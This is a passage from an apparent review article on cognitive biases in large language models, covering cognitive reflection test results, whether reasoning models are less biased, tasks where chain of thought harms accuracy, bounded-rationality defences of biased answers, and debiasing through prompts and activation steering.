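### Trick questions before and after ChatGPT

The bat-and-ball problem belongs to the cognitive reflection test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. According to *Illusions of reflection* (2025), a valid CRT question needs an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, and a single correct answer that people can reach by reflection.

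Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave such questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They used 50 new questions of each of three types:

- A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera seems to cost 40 cents but costs 20.
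- Seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets. It seems that four people would take four hours to tailor four jackets, but they would also take seven.
- A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. It seems that the cave would be half full after 30 days, but this takes 59.

They also used 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption. In one, they asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they asked it separately where the church was, and counted the first answer as an intuitive error only if the second was correct.

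The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), because they mostly failed to understand the questions. The rate of this error was below 5% in the earliest models and 21% in a mid-sized version of GPT-3. It rose to between 70% and 90% in the largest versions, then fell sharply in ChatGPT. The table includes davinci-003, the most capable of the models before ChatGPT.

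| | CRT: correct | CRT: intuitive error | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

Bias therefore grew with model size before it disappeared, because a model must be able to process a trick question before it can give the intuitive but wrong answer. A comparison of only the GPT-3 models would have suggested that scale makes the bias worse.

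ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, so Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement. When they told the models to give only the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, while ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88% and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. Both models could still solve most of the questions without writing out their reasoning.

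The team also told davinci-003 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often made a different mistake instead. A drop in human-like errors therefore does not always bring an equal gain in accuracy.

Because the questions were new, the models could not repeat memorised answers, but they could still have memorised a method. Two solved examples raised davinci-003's accuracy on the jacket problems from 2% to 92%, since the answer is always the time stated in the question. On the doubling problems, where the answer is the total time minus one unit, seven examples raised its accuracy from 12% to 92%. ChatGPT may have seen many such puzzles in training. That is less likely to explain its results on the semantic illusions, which have no common formula.

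Size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement either. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), notes that OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training davinci-003, so the two are probably similar in size. It suggests that more elaborate training on human preferences or exposure to similar puzzles could be responsible, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to tell.

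A model could also do well on the CRT by learning to avoid whichever answer looks obvious. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tested this by giving Jev the same 150 questions along with control versions in which the intuitive answer was correct. Jev was right on 99% of the originals and 96% of the controls, so it was not simply avoiding the obvious answer. Jev chose from four options, though, which is easier than answering freely.

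Recent models can still give intuitive wrong answers when they imitate people. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models answered Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions while imitating specific human profiles. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the intuitive wrong answer 25.5% of the time on one version of the test, compared with 41.1% for people. Turning its thinking off removed most of these errors. The extra reasoning may have helped the model imitate the profiles, in which case the errors don't show that it couldn't solve the problems.

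### Reasoning models and their siblings

In a 2026 preprint, Kraishan tested whether reasoning also helps with decisions that are not puzzles. The preprint covers anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it).

Kraishan tested seven models from four families on 30 vignettes, five per bias, in 12,350 calls. He compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. For GPT-5.1, this was the same model with thinking turned off. Thinking cannot be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so he compared them with separate models, which may differ in other ways.

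He measured the size of each bias by the absolute value of the signed score, |s|, which ignores direction. The average score was between 0.2 and 0.3. The reasoning models scored slightly higher than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four families, by an average of 0.031, but this difference was not significant (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to +0.074, so reasoning is unlikely to have reduced the score by more than about 0.01 on these items.

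Kraishan also asked the reasoning models to think for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and recorded how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,300 and 1,650, and often exceeded the lowest limit. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens, but only Claude was tested both without thinking and at several clearly different lengths. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

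The table shows the average signed score for each bias. The p-values are corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | Average score | p | Models leaning the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 | 7 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 | 7 of 7 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 | 7 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 | 7 of 7 |
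| Availability | −0.035 | .256 | 6 of 7 |

Only anchoring biased the models in the same direction as humans. The framing effect was reliably reversed. Loss aversion had the largest average effect but, with only five items, it was not statistically significant. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the models, producing the opposite errors, but his experiment does not test this.

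The loss-aversion items also complicate the comparison between reasoning models and their siblings. They make up a sixth of the test but roughly a third of the average |s|. Maximising expected value gives a strongly negative score on these items, so if reasoning made models better at it, |s| would rise there and could hide a fall on the other items. Kraishan also tested each bias separately and found none that fell reliably with more reasoning, but with five items per bias, the test could have detected only a large and consistent fall.

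Surprisingly, the framing effect was reversed, so models responded more favourably to a performance figure when the prompt described it unfavourably. A score of −0.336 is a shift of two steps on a seven-point scale. Some of the benchmark's treatment prompts list the answer options in reverse, and an error in correcting for this could produce a large shift in the same direction in every model. Checking some of the responses by hand would show whether this happened.

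The direction of a framing effect can also depend on the problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev on the original and edited versions of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points in the original version, the direction expected in people, but lowered it by 11 points in the edited version. Jev still chose the certain outcome almost every time, so its choices alone would have shown almost no framing effect.

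Kraishan's results are therefore good evidence against assuming that a reasoning model is less biased, but weaker evidence that reasoning has no effect. All seven models are also much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Tasks on which thinking does harm

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they think in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chain of thought also harms models on six of these tasks. The tasks test the assumption that deliberation improves judgment, though none of them measures a classic cognitive bias.

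A chain of thought clearly lowered performance on three:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with a chain of thought, where guessing would give 50%.
- **Face recognition.** The model had to find a person it had just seen among five faces that all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, five of them significantly. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.
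- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought.

In the vehicle task, GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought stayed at about 80%, as if the model kept applying the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. When the team told it to match licence plates, it did as well as without a chain of thought. The model could therefore have reached the right answer through written reasoning, but by default it used a worse method.

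Chain-of-thought reasoning did not consistently lower accuracy on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a problem about tilting glasses of water, and it mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People do badly at the apartment task when they deliberate, probably because they can't remember all the features, but a model's prompt contains the whole list.

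The only reasoning model in the study, o1-preview, scored lower on one task and higher on another than GPT-4o did when answering without a chain of thought. On a subset of the grammar problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 94.0%. On 30 of the contradiction problems, o1-preview scored 86.5%, compared with GPT-4o's 51.0% on the full set. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so these gaps do not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

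Later studies found similar variation. *BrainBench* reports that extended thinking helped with questions that depend on social context but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy commonly rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

Such curves can be misleading, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard, and they make more errors on hard problems at any length. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence, using questions about what other people believe. Longer reasoning was again associated with failure, but limiting thinking tokens reduced the harm, which suggests that the extra reasoning partly caused the failures.

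### Whether the model can work out the answer

Reasoning may reduce a bias when the model can work out a checkable answer step by step, which would explain most of these findings. CRT questions and syllogisms have such answers, and chain of thought greatly reduced belief bias on syllogisms. A manager's decision about how much of a budget to allocate has no such answer, and anchoring persisted in Kraishan's experiment on that decision.

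Choices between gambles are a useful test, because a model can calculate which option is worth more on average. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. The correlation with this agent was 0.14 for people. Among the leading models, it was between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models and below 0.5 for the others.

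Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training made the difference. The "Think" version of Olmo-3-7B was much closer to the payoff-maximising agent than the "Instruct" version, although both came from the same base model. However, the study used only three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out the ways people depart from expected value.

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to framing, but they measured something different from the framing effect in the disease problem. There, both wordings describe the same outcomes, so a consistent agent makes the same choice twice. In their experiment, the second version turns gains into losses, so an agent that maximises expected payoff should switch. Their measure of consistency is

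1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

where p_gain and p_loss are the probabilities of choosing the same gamble in the two versions. Someone who avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses also switches, and so counts as consistent despite showing the reflection effect. The result shows that reasoning models calculate well, but not that they ignore a mere change of wording.

Strong preferences remain when calculation can't separate the options. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models made more consistent choices with thinking turned on. They studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. With thinking on, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected value and showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones (ambiguity aversion), even when the team treated the two bets as equal in expected value.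 It also showed a reversed endowment effect. This fits the split between beliefs and preferences in Bini's results.

Advice is a harder case, because people can reasonably disagree about how much risk to take. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. For each scenario, one prompt gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not getting it, 40%. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether to take the proposed action.

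The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. In 92% of the changes, they moved from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt stressed the bad outcome. Both shifts match the direction of the human bias, the opposite of Kraishan's result for framing.

Reasoning models were not clearly better. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, which are not reasoning models. Any of these models could convert a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success, but the task didn't require it, because each prompt was presented separately and already contained a usable number.

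Longer reasoning may not remove a bias, even on a task with a checkable answer, if the model can't reach that answer by writing out steps. The grammar and face tasks have correct answers, but words are a poor way to find them. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat people on Wason's card task in almost every condition, but they showed signs of the availability heuristic when they judged word frequencies. Those judgments can be checked by counting words in a large collection of text, but a model can't find the count by reasoning about the question.

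A model given more computation may repeat the same mistake if it has no way to check its answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that a model's characteristic errors persist when it generates answers, reasons about them and evaluates its own work. Taking the most common of several answers would not remove an error that most of them share.

### A test that could decide

A decisive test could use one kind of bias, such as the disease problem, and vary only whether calculation favours an answer. In the original problem, the certain option saves 200 people and the gamble saves 200 on average, so calculation favours neither. It would favour the gamble if the certain option saved only 100 people, and the certain option if it saved 400. The test would present each version with both the "save" and "die" wordings.

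If reasoning removes biases only by calculation, it should eliminate the framing effect when the averages differ but leave it when they are equal. If it makes models ignore wording more generally, the effect should disappear in both cases. If it does neither, the effect should remain in both cases.

The comparison should use the same model with thinking turned off and with thinking at several lengths, and researchers should record how many tokens it actually uses. They should also say what kind of extra computation they are testing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that the term covers several methods. One long chain of thought may not have the same effect as a vote among many short ones.

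The test would need many new scenarios and a score that separates inconsistency from a steady preference for risk. It would also need a model that, with thinking turned off, shows the framing effect even when the averages differ. Otherwise, reasoning would have no bias to remove in that condition.

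## When a biased answer is a mistake

An answer that breaks a rule of logic or probability is a mistake only if that rule is the right standard for the question. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about which standard suits people, who have limited time and incomplete information. Only some of the arguments for excusing people also apply to language models.

### Rationality with limited time and knowledge

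In the 1950s, the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected to the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can always work out which is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted a concept of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. He called it bounded rationality. One of his proposals was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough.

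The encyclopedia also quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things they already know, so probability theory strictly requires them to calculate it. But this would be wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made related objections to Tversky and Kahneman's work. In 1996, he argued that they judged people by overly narrow norms and explained the errors with vague heuristics. His own approach, ecological rationality, judges a shortcut by how well it works in the environment where people use it. A shortcut that ignores most of the available information can even give better predictions than a more elaborate method. Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, into two parts:

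expected squared error = bias² + variance

Here "bias" means the average error. A method that is always 3 units too high has a mean squared error of 9, which is better than the 25 of a method that is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Simon and Gigerenzer among those who change the standard of rationality to suit limited minds, and Kahneman and Tversky among those who think people fail to meet the standard.

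Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to make the new standard precise with a definition from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. On their view, a rational person uses the best strategy that a mind with limited time and computing power could carry out. Gigerenzer denies that this is bounded rationality. Collins explains in *Four perspectives on human decision making* that finding the best strategy under constraints can be harder than solving the original problem. One reply is that evolution or learning might find a good strategy without anyone calculating it.

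### Why stopping early can pay

Anchoring is the best-developed example of resource-rational analysis. Thorstad, in *Cognitive bias in large language models: A vindicatory approach*, illustrates it with estimates of the year George Washington was first elected president. People may start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust upwards. A typical answer is about 1786.5, below the correct answer of 1789.

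Suppose each step of adjustment halves the remaining distance to 1789, which stands for the answer that the person's knowledge would support after unlimited thought. If a step costs c, a year of error costs k and the starting distance is d, the total cost after n steps is

C(n) = cn + kd/2ⁿ

The table shows the result for invented costs of c = 2 and k = 1, with d = 13.

| Steps | Estimate | Cost of error | Cost of steps | Total cost |
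|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1776.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 1782.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1785.8 | 3.3 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1787.4 | 1.6 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1788.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |

A third step would add a penalty of 2 and remove only 1.6 years of error, at a penalty of 1 per year, so the person should stop after two. The answer is then about three years too low, on the side of the anchor. If the penalty for each year of error were 2, the third step would be worth taking and the bias would shrink.

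Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, present a model in which a person adjusts an estimate in random steps. According to *Pause before action*, the person in this kind of model repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more probable. The 2012 paper found that decisions could be reasonably accurate long before the starting value stopped influencing the estimate.

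Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in two experiments. People adjusted less when taking time was penalized and more when errors were penalized, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or were given it. This result is hard to reconcile with the findings above that incentives do not reliably reduce anchoring.

The theory explains why someone might stop adjusting early, but not why they would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Thorstad makes the same point about the United Nations experiment. He adds that for two decades, studies that traced people's thinking found no adjustment in such cases.

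### Thorstad's three cases

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) is optimistic about many alleged biases but willing to accept that some are real and harmful. He treats a model's answer as biased if the same answer would show a bias in a person. An earlier version of the paper has the subtitle "Cautious optimism meets anti-Panglossian meliorism". Pangloss is the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that we live in the best of all possible worlds, and critics accuse defenders of human rationality of sharing Pangloss's outlook.

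**The card task.** Thorstad's version of Wason's task has an ace, a king, a two and a seven, with the rule that every ace has a two on its other side. People tend to choose the ace and the two instead of the ace and the seven. Thorstad borrows a defence of this choice that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater developed for people in 1994. They assume that people want to find out whether aces and twos go together or are unrelated, and that people expect both cards to be rare.

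Suppose that one card in ten has an ace and one in five has a two. If every ace has a two behind it, half of the twos have an ace behind them. If aces and twos are unrelated, a tenth of the twos do. Among cards without a two, such as the seven, the share with an ace behind them differs less, at 0% in the first case and 10% in the second. If both cases are equally likely at the start, turning over the ace reduces uncertainty by 0.61 bits on average, the two by 0.15, the seven by 0.05 and the king by 0.01.

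Chinchilla, one of the models Lampinen's team tested, often chose the card corresponding to the two. Thorstad concludes that its answers were no more biased than people's. But the team also found that models chose the card corresponding to the king more often than people did. That card is the least useful on Oaksford and Chater's account, so their defence seems to fit people better than models.

**Drug interactions.** Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. About 85% of the examples were "negative", meaning no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on all the data, the model chose "negative" 72% of the time, which gave it an availability bias score of 52 points.

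Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should rely on what it has learned about how common each category is. On this view, 72% is too low. His objection to the 20% standard is convincing, because that figure depends on how many categories the researchers happened to use. If they had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, the "unbiased" rate for "negative" would have been 50%.

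His description of the results is less accurate. He writes that the tendency increased with the amount of training data, but the score was 77.7 after 100 examples and 39.7 after 1,000. A score of 77.7 means that the model chose "negative" 97.7% of the time. That is too often if the model was supposed to match the frequencies in the data, but not if it was supposed to choose the most probable category each time.

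Jones and Steinhardt also tested anchoring in code generation, using Codex and a similar model. Before each programming problem, they placed a function that began with up to eight lines of the correct solution and ended with tempting but wrong lines, such as an instruction to print a value instead of returning it. The models solved fewer problems and often copied some of the wrong lines.

Thorstad objects that this function was relevant to the problem, since it resembled the solution and usually contained part of it. The models had also been trained mostly on helpful prompts, so it was reasonable for them to treat the function as helpful. To show a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to prove that the models relied on the function too much.

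This defence means that the models' answers haven't been proved to be mistakes, but they may still be. Each prompt also described what the program should do and gave examples of correct inputs and outputs. A careful programmer could have used these to identify the wrong lines and reject them.

Thorstad also uses an argument from Lampinen's team. If very different kinds of agent give the same apparently biased answer, that answer is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. But language models learn from human text, so their mistakes are not independent of people's.

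The bias that Thorstad accepts is framing. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) reports several human biases in language models, and according to Thorstad, the models it tested showed the human pattern on the disease problem. He considers this good evidence of a real and undesirable effect. The later version of his paper no longer assesses framing, but lists it among alleged biases that need further study, such as base-rate neglect, the certainty effect and confirmation bias.

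### Which defences work for a model

It can be reasonable for a person or a model to follow a number that may be evidence. In Thorstad's example, people offer more for a house with a higher listing price because the price carries information about the house's value. A model that follows a forecast in its prompt may be doing something similar. But this defence fails if the model follows a number that the prompt says is random, as Qwen3-8B did in Jhang's experiment.

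The way an option is described can also carry information. A doctor who mentions a treatment's 90% survival rate may be recommending it, while one who mentions the 10% mortality rate may be giving a warning. Someone who hears that a programme will save 200 people might take this to mean at least 200. Jones and Steinhardt ruled out this reading by writing "exactly", and GPT-3 still showed a framing effect. To rule out an implied recommendation or warning, researchers could tell the model that they chose the description by tossing a coin.

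The argument from scarce computation is weaker for models than for people. A person who thinks for longer gives up time and effort. A model that answers directly does about the same computation for each token and can't save any by stopping early, and the developer or user pays for the tokens. A shortcut may still be the best strategy a particular network can carry out before it has to answer. But bounded optimality would require training to have found the best possible settings for that network, which nobody has shown.

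Thorstad argues that models have enough computing power for complex probability calculations. This supports his defence on the card task but makes it harder to excuse other errors as the result of limited computing power.

If anchoring resulted from too little computation, more thinking should reduce it. Kraishan found that no amount of extra thinking lowered anchoring on all five of his items. Telling the models to restate the anchor before answering lowered it on all five, although restating takes very little computation. With only five items, the effect of restating was not quite significant (p = .057), but it suggests that the models had enough computation and used it badly.

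### When the instruction fixes the standard

Prior beliefs are useful when the premises of an argument are uncertain. If a valid argument leads to an absurd conclusion, one of its premises is probably false, so it makes sense to reject the conclusion. In an example Thorstad repeats from Oaksford and Chater, the premise is that if Tweety is a bird, he can fly, and the conclusion is that if Tweety is a bird and is one second old, he can fly. The argument is valid in classical logic when "if" has its usual logical meaning, but it shouldn't persuade anyone.

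The opposing view is that this doesn't matter when the instruction is to judge validity alone, because validity doesn't depend on how likely the premises or the conclusion are to be true. Evans's students were told to assume that the passages were true. A student who accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable answered a different question from the one asked.

Defenders can reply that the person or model may not have understood the question in the logician's sense. Thorstad says it is controversial whether people can understand it that way, but he thinks Chinchilla can. He cites results in which what he calls five rounds of pretraining on logical problems nearly eliminated its belief bias. (Lampinen's team reported that content effects remained when they added worked examples to the prompt.) If Thorstad is right about Chinchilla, his defence applies only when the instruction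 is unclear, because a model that can follow the logical standard makes a mistake when it ignores a clear instruction to do so.

The same applies to the models whose belief bias nearly disappeared when they used a chain of thought. They could apply the standard but did not do so reliably when they answered directly. Relying on believability may still be a good habit overall, since most questions people ask are about what is true.

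### Answers that no defence covers

Contradictory choices are the clearest mistakes, because identifying them doesn't require a disputed standard or missing information. In the moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues, a model with a strong yes-no bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave a call to help a roommate, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call. These answers can't both be right, however much one values helping.

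A person who gives different answers on different days may have changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about people whose preferences seem inconsistent, because the rules of rational choice apply to preferences held at the same time. This explanation doesn't work for a model, because its weights stay the same between two independent calls. Only the wording or the random choice of tokens can explain the difference.

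Random choice explains some contradictions in a model's answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count variation between runs as a form of irrationality, but it isn't irrational for a model to pick different options on different runs if it favours neither. A contradiction is a mistake when the model strongly favours one option under one wording and the other under an equivalent wording.

The certainty effect is harder to classify. It breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both become less likely by the same proportion. Several theories of choice, including prospect theory, drop this axiom. But prospect theory describes what people do, so it doesn't show that the effect is rational.

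## Whether prompts or changes to a model's activations remove a bias

Developers and users will want to prevent biased answers that are mistakes, and their attempts also test explanations for the bias. If rewording the prompt is enough, the bias probably depended on surface features of the question, but if only changing the model's internal activations works, the cause is probably how the model represents the problem.

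A method can lower a bias score without removing the bias. It may instead reverse the bias or move the errors to questions that the score doesn't count.

### Warnings and rewritten prompts

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments*, tested two prompts that researchers had developed to reduce bias in crowdsourcing workers. An awareness reminder names the bias and asks the model to be aware of it. A social projection prompt asks the model to answer as most people would.

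GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to a question, in 12,000 comparisons for each of six biases. To measure the bandwagon effect, the team added a statement such as "80% of people believe that System Star is better", once in favour of each answer. The table shows how often the model sided with the majority both times, which would happen 25% of the time if it chose at random.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
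|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Request for reasons | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Awareness reminder | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Social projection | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The reminder halved the effect in GPT-3.5. The jump to 95.5% under social projection may not be an error, because that prompt states what 80% of people believe and asks what most people would say.

The score excludes cases where the model went against the majority both times. If the reminder had made the models contrarian, the bias would have reversed, but the score would still have improved.

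The reminder shifted GPT-4's order bias toward the second answer. Without the reminder, GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first in 6.2% of pairs and whichever came second in 9.0%. With it, the figures were 4.3% and 11.0%, so the total stayed at about 15%. GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers increased slightly with the reminder. The reminder clearly mitigated only the bandwagon effect, not all six biases as claimed in the abstract.

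A reminder also requires someone to know which bias to expect. *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called self-help, in which the model rewrites its own prompt to remove whatever might bias it. For example, it could delete the irrelevant number from an anchoring question.

If self-help works, it shows that the model can recognise a biasing cue, but the cue might still affect its answer if left in the prompt. Rewriting the prompt could also delete useful evidence, such as a forecast from a reliable source. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) argues that self-help struggles in realistic settings, where a prompt may contain one bias or several. Its method checks whether a prompt contains a bias and analyses any bias it finds before trying to remove it.

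Prompts seem to have a limited effect on many biases. *The Bias is in the Details* reports that more specific prompts reduced biased answers by up to 14.9%, while using larger models reduced them by up to 39.5%. Telling GPT-4 to ignore an anchor barely helped, but restating the anchor seemed to help the models in Kraishan's experiment.

### Steering four families of bias

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, compared prompts with steering on four families of bias:

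- Judgment biases, such as anchoring and continuing a project because of past costs. The test items came from Malberg's benchmark.
- Information-processing biases, which the team measured by whether the order of two answers affected which one the model preferred.
- Social biases, which the team measured with questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain enough information for an answer. This family is closer to prejudice than to cognitive bias.
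- Response biases, which the team measured by how often the model chose the first option in the survey questions that Tjuatja and colleagues had used.

An instruction to avoid bias had very different effects across the four families of bias. It raised the score for ignoring option position by 40.5 points in the response family and accuracy by 5.9 points in the social family. It made little difference in the information-processing family and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points in the judgment family. The team concludes that judgment and information-processing biases are deeper than response and social biases.

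The team tested steering on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They wrote pairs of prompts describing a mental shortcut, one recommending it and the other warning against it. They averaged the difference in activations between the two to get a steering vector for each family of biases, then scaled the vector and subtracted it at one layer while the model answered. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. On 25 tests of other abilities, Llama lost less than one point on average. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgment biases and 10.8 for information processing, but only 0.3 for social biases and 1.1 for response biases.

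The control experiments weaken the case that these directions represent particular biases. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction from one family worked about as well on the other families as on its own. A strong push in almost any direction may disturb whatever produces the biased answers, and in Qwen it disturbed much else. The experiment therefore doesn't show that judgment biases lie deeper in the model. The team also chose among 93 combinations of layer and strength using 100 questions per family, so some of the reduction may be due to chance.

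### Steering that depends on the argument

Bertolazzi's debiasing vector for syllogisms shifted the model's activations in the same direction for every argument. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested both a fixed shift and one that depends on the argument. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

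They found the fixed direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. The best result was for Llama 3.2 1B, where accuracy rose from 58.17% to 73.56% and the content effect fell from 44.04 to 6.35 points. But no steering strength they tried improved Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

The reason was that a push one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, while a push the other way improved it on invalid ones. To some extent, the vector made the model more willing to say "valid" or "invalid", which corrects some errors and causes others. The team therefore chose the direction of the push separately for each argument:

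1. They stored the model's activations for a set of training arguments, along with whether each was valid.
2. For a new argument, they found the stored arguments with the most similar activations.
3. If most of these were valid, they pushed in the direction that helps with valid arguments. Otherwise, they pushed the other way.

With this method, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and its content effect fell from 17.50 to 4.04. Much of this large gain may come from the second step, because comparing an argument with labelled examples already classifies it as valid or invalid, and the push then moves the model towards that verdict. The result suggests that the activations contain better information about validity than the model's answers reflect. The team could test what steering adds by comparing the steered model's answers with the verdicts from the stored examples alone.

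Prompting with worked examples did much worse. Four examples lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 75.67% to 51.92% and raised its content effect from 14.42 to 65.12.

Valentino and colleagues also tested the fixed push on other tasks. It made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with the largest loss in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 62.2% to 52.2% on a test of deduction and from 92.0% to 85.6% on a test of noticing when formal logic leads to a factually unacceptable conclusion. The loss on both tests suggests general damage, although a model that has learned to ignore content might be expected to fail the second one anyway. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly on the deduction test.

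The team chose the steering strength using the ratio of accuracy to content effect, which can rise even when the model becomes less accurate. When Llama 3.1 8B had worked examples in its prompt, steering lowered its accuracy from 40.58% to 30.67%, but the ratio rose from 2.00 to 2.07 because the content effect also fell.

### Leaving the logic to a program

Valentino and others then organised a competition on content effects as Task 11 of SemEval 2026, part of a series of shared tests for language-processing systems. Participants' systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, in English and other languages, sometimes with irrelevant premises added. The organisers encouraged solutions that would help explain how reasoning biases arise, but some of the most successful ones avoided the problem by using something other than the language model to judge validity.

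The organisers ranked systems by

score = accuracy/(1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE is the content effect. Both accuracy and CE are on a scale from 0 to 100. A system with an accuracy of 95% and a content effect of 2 percentage points therefore scores 95/(1 + ln 3), or about 45. If CE were a fraction, 0.02, the score would be about 93, but the published results fit only percentage points.

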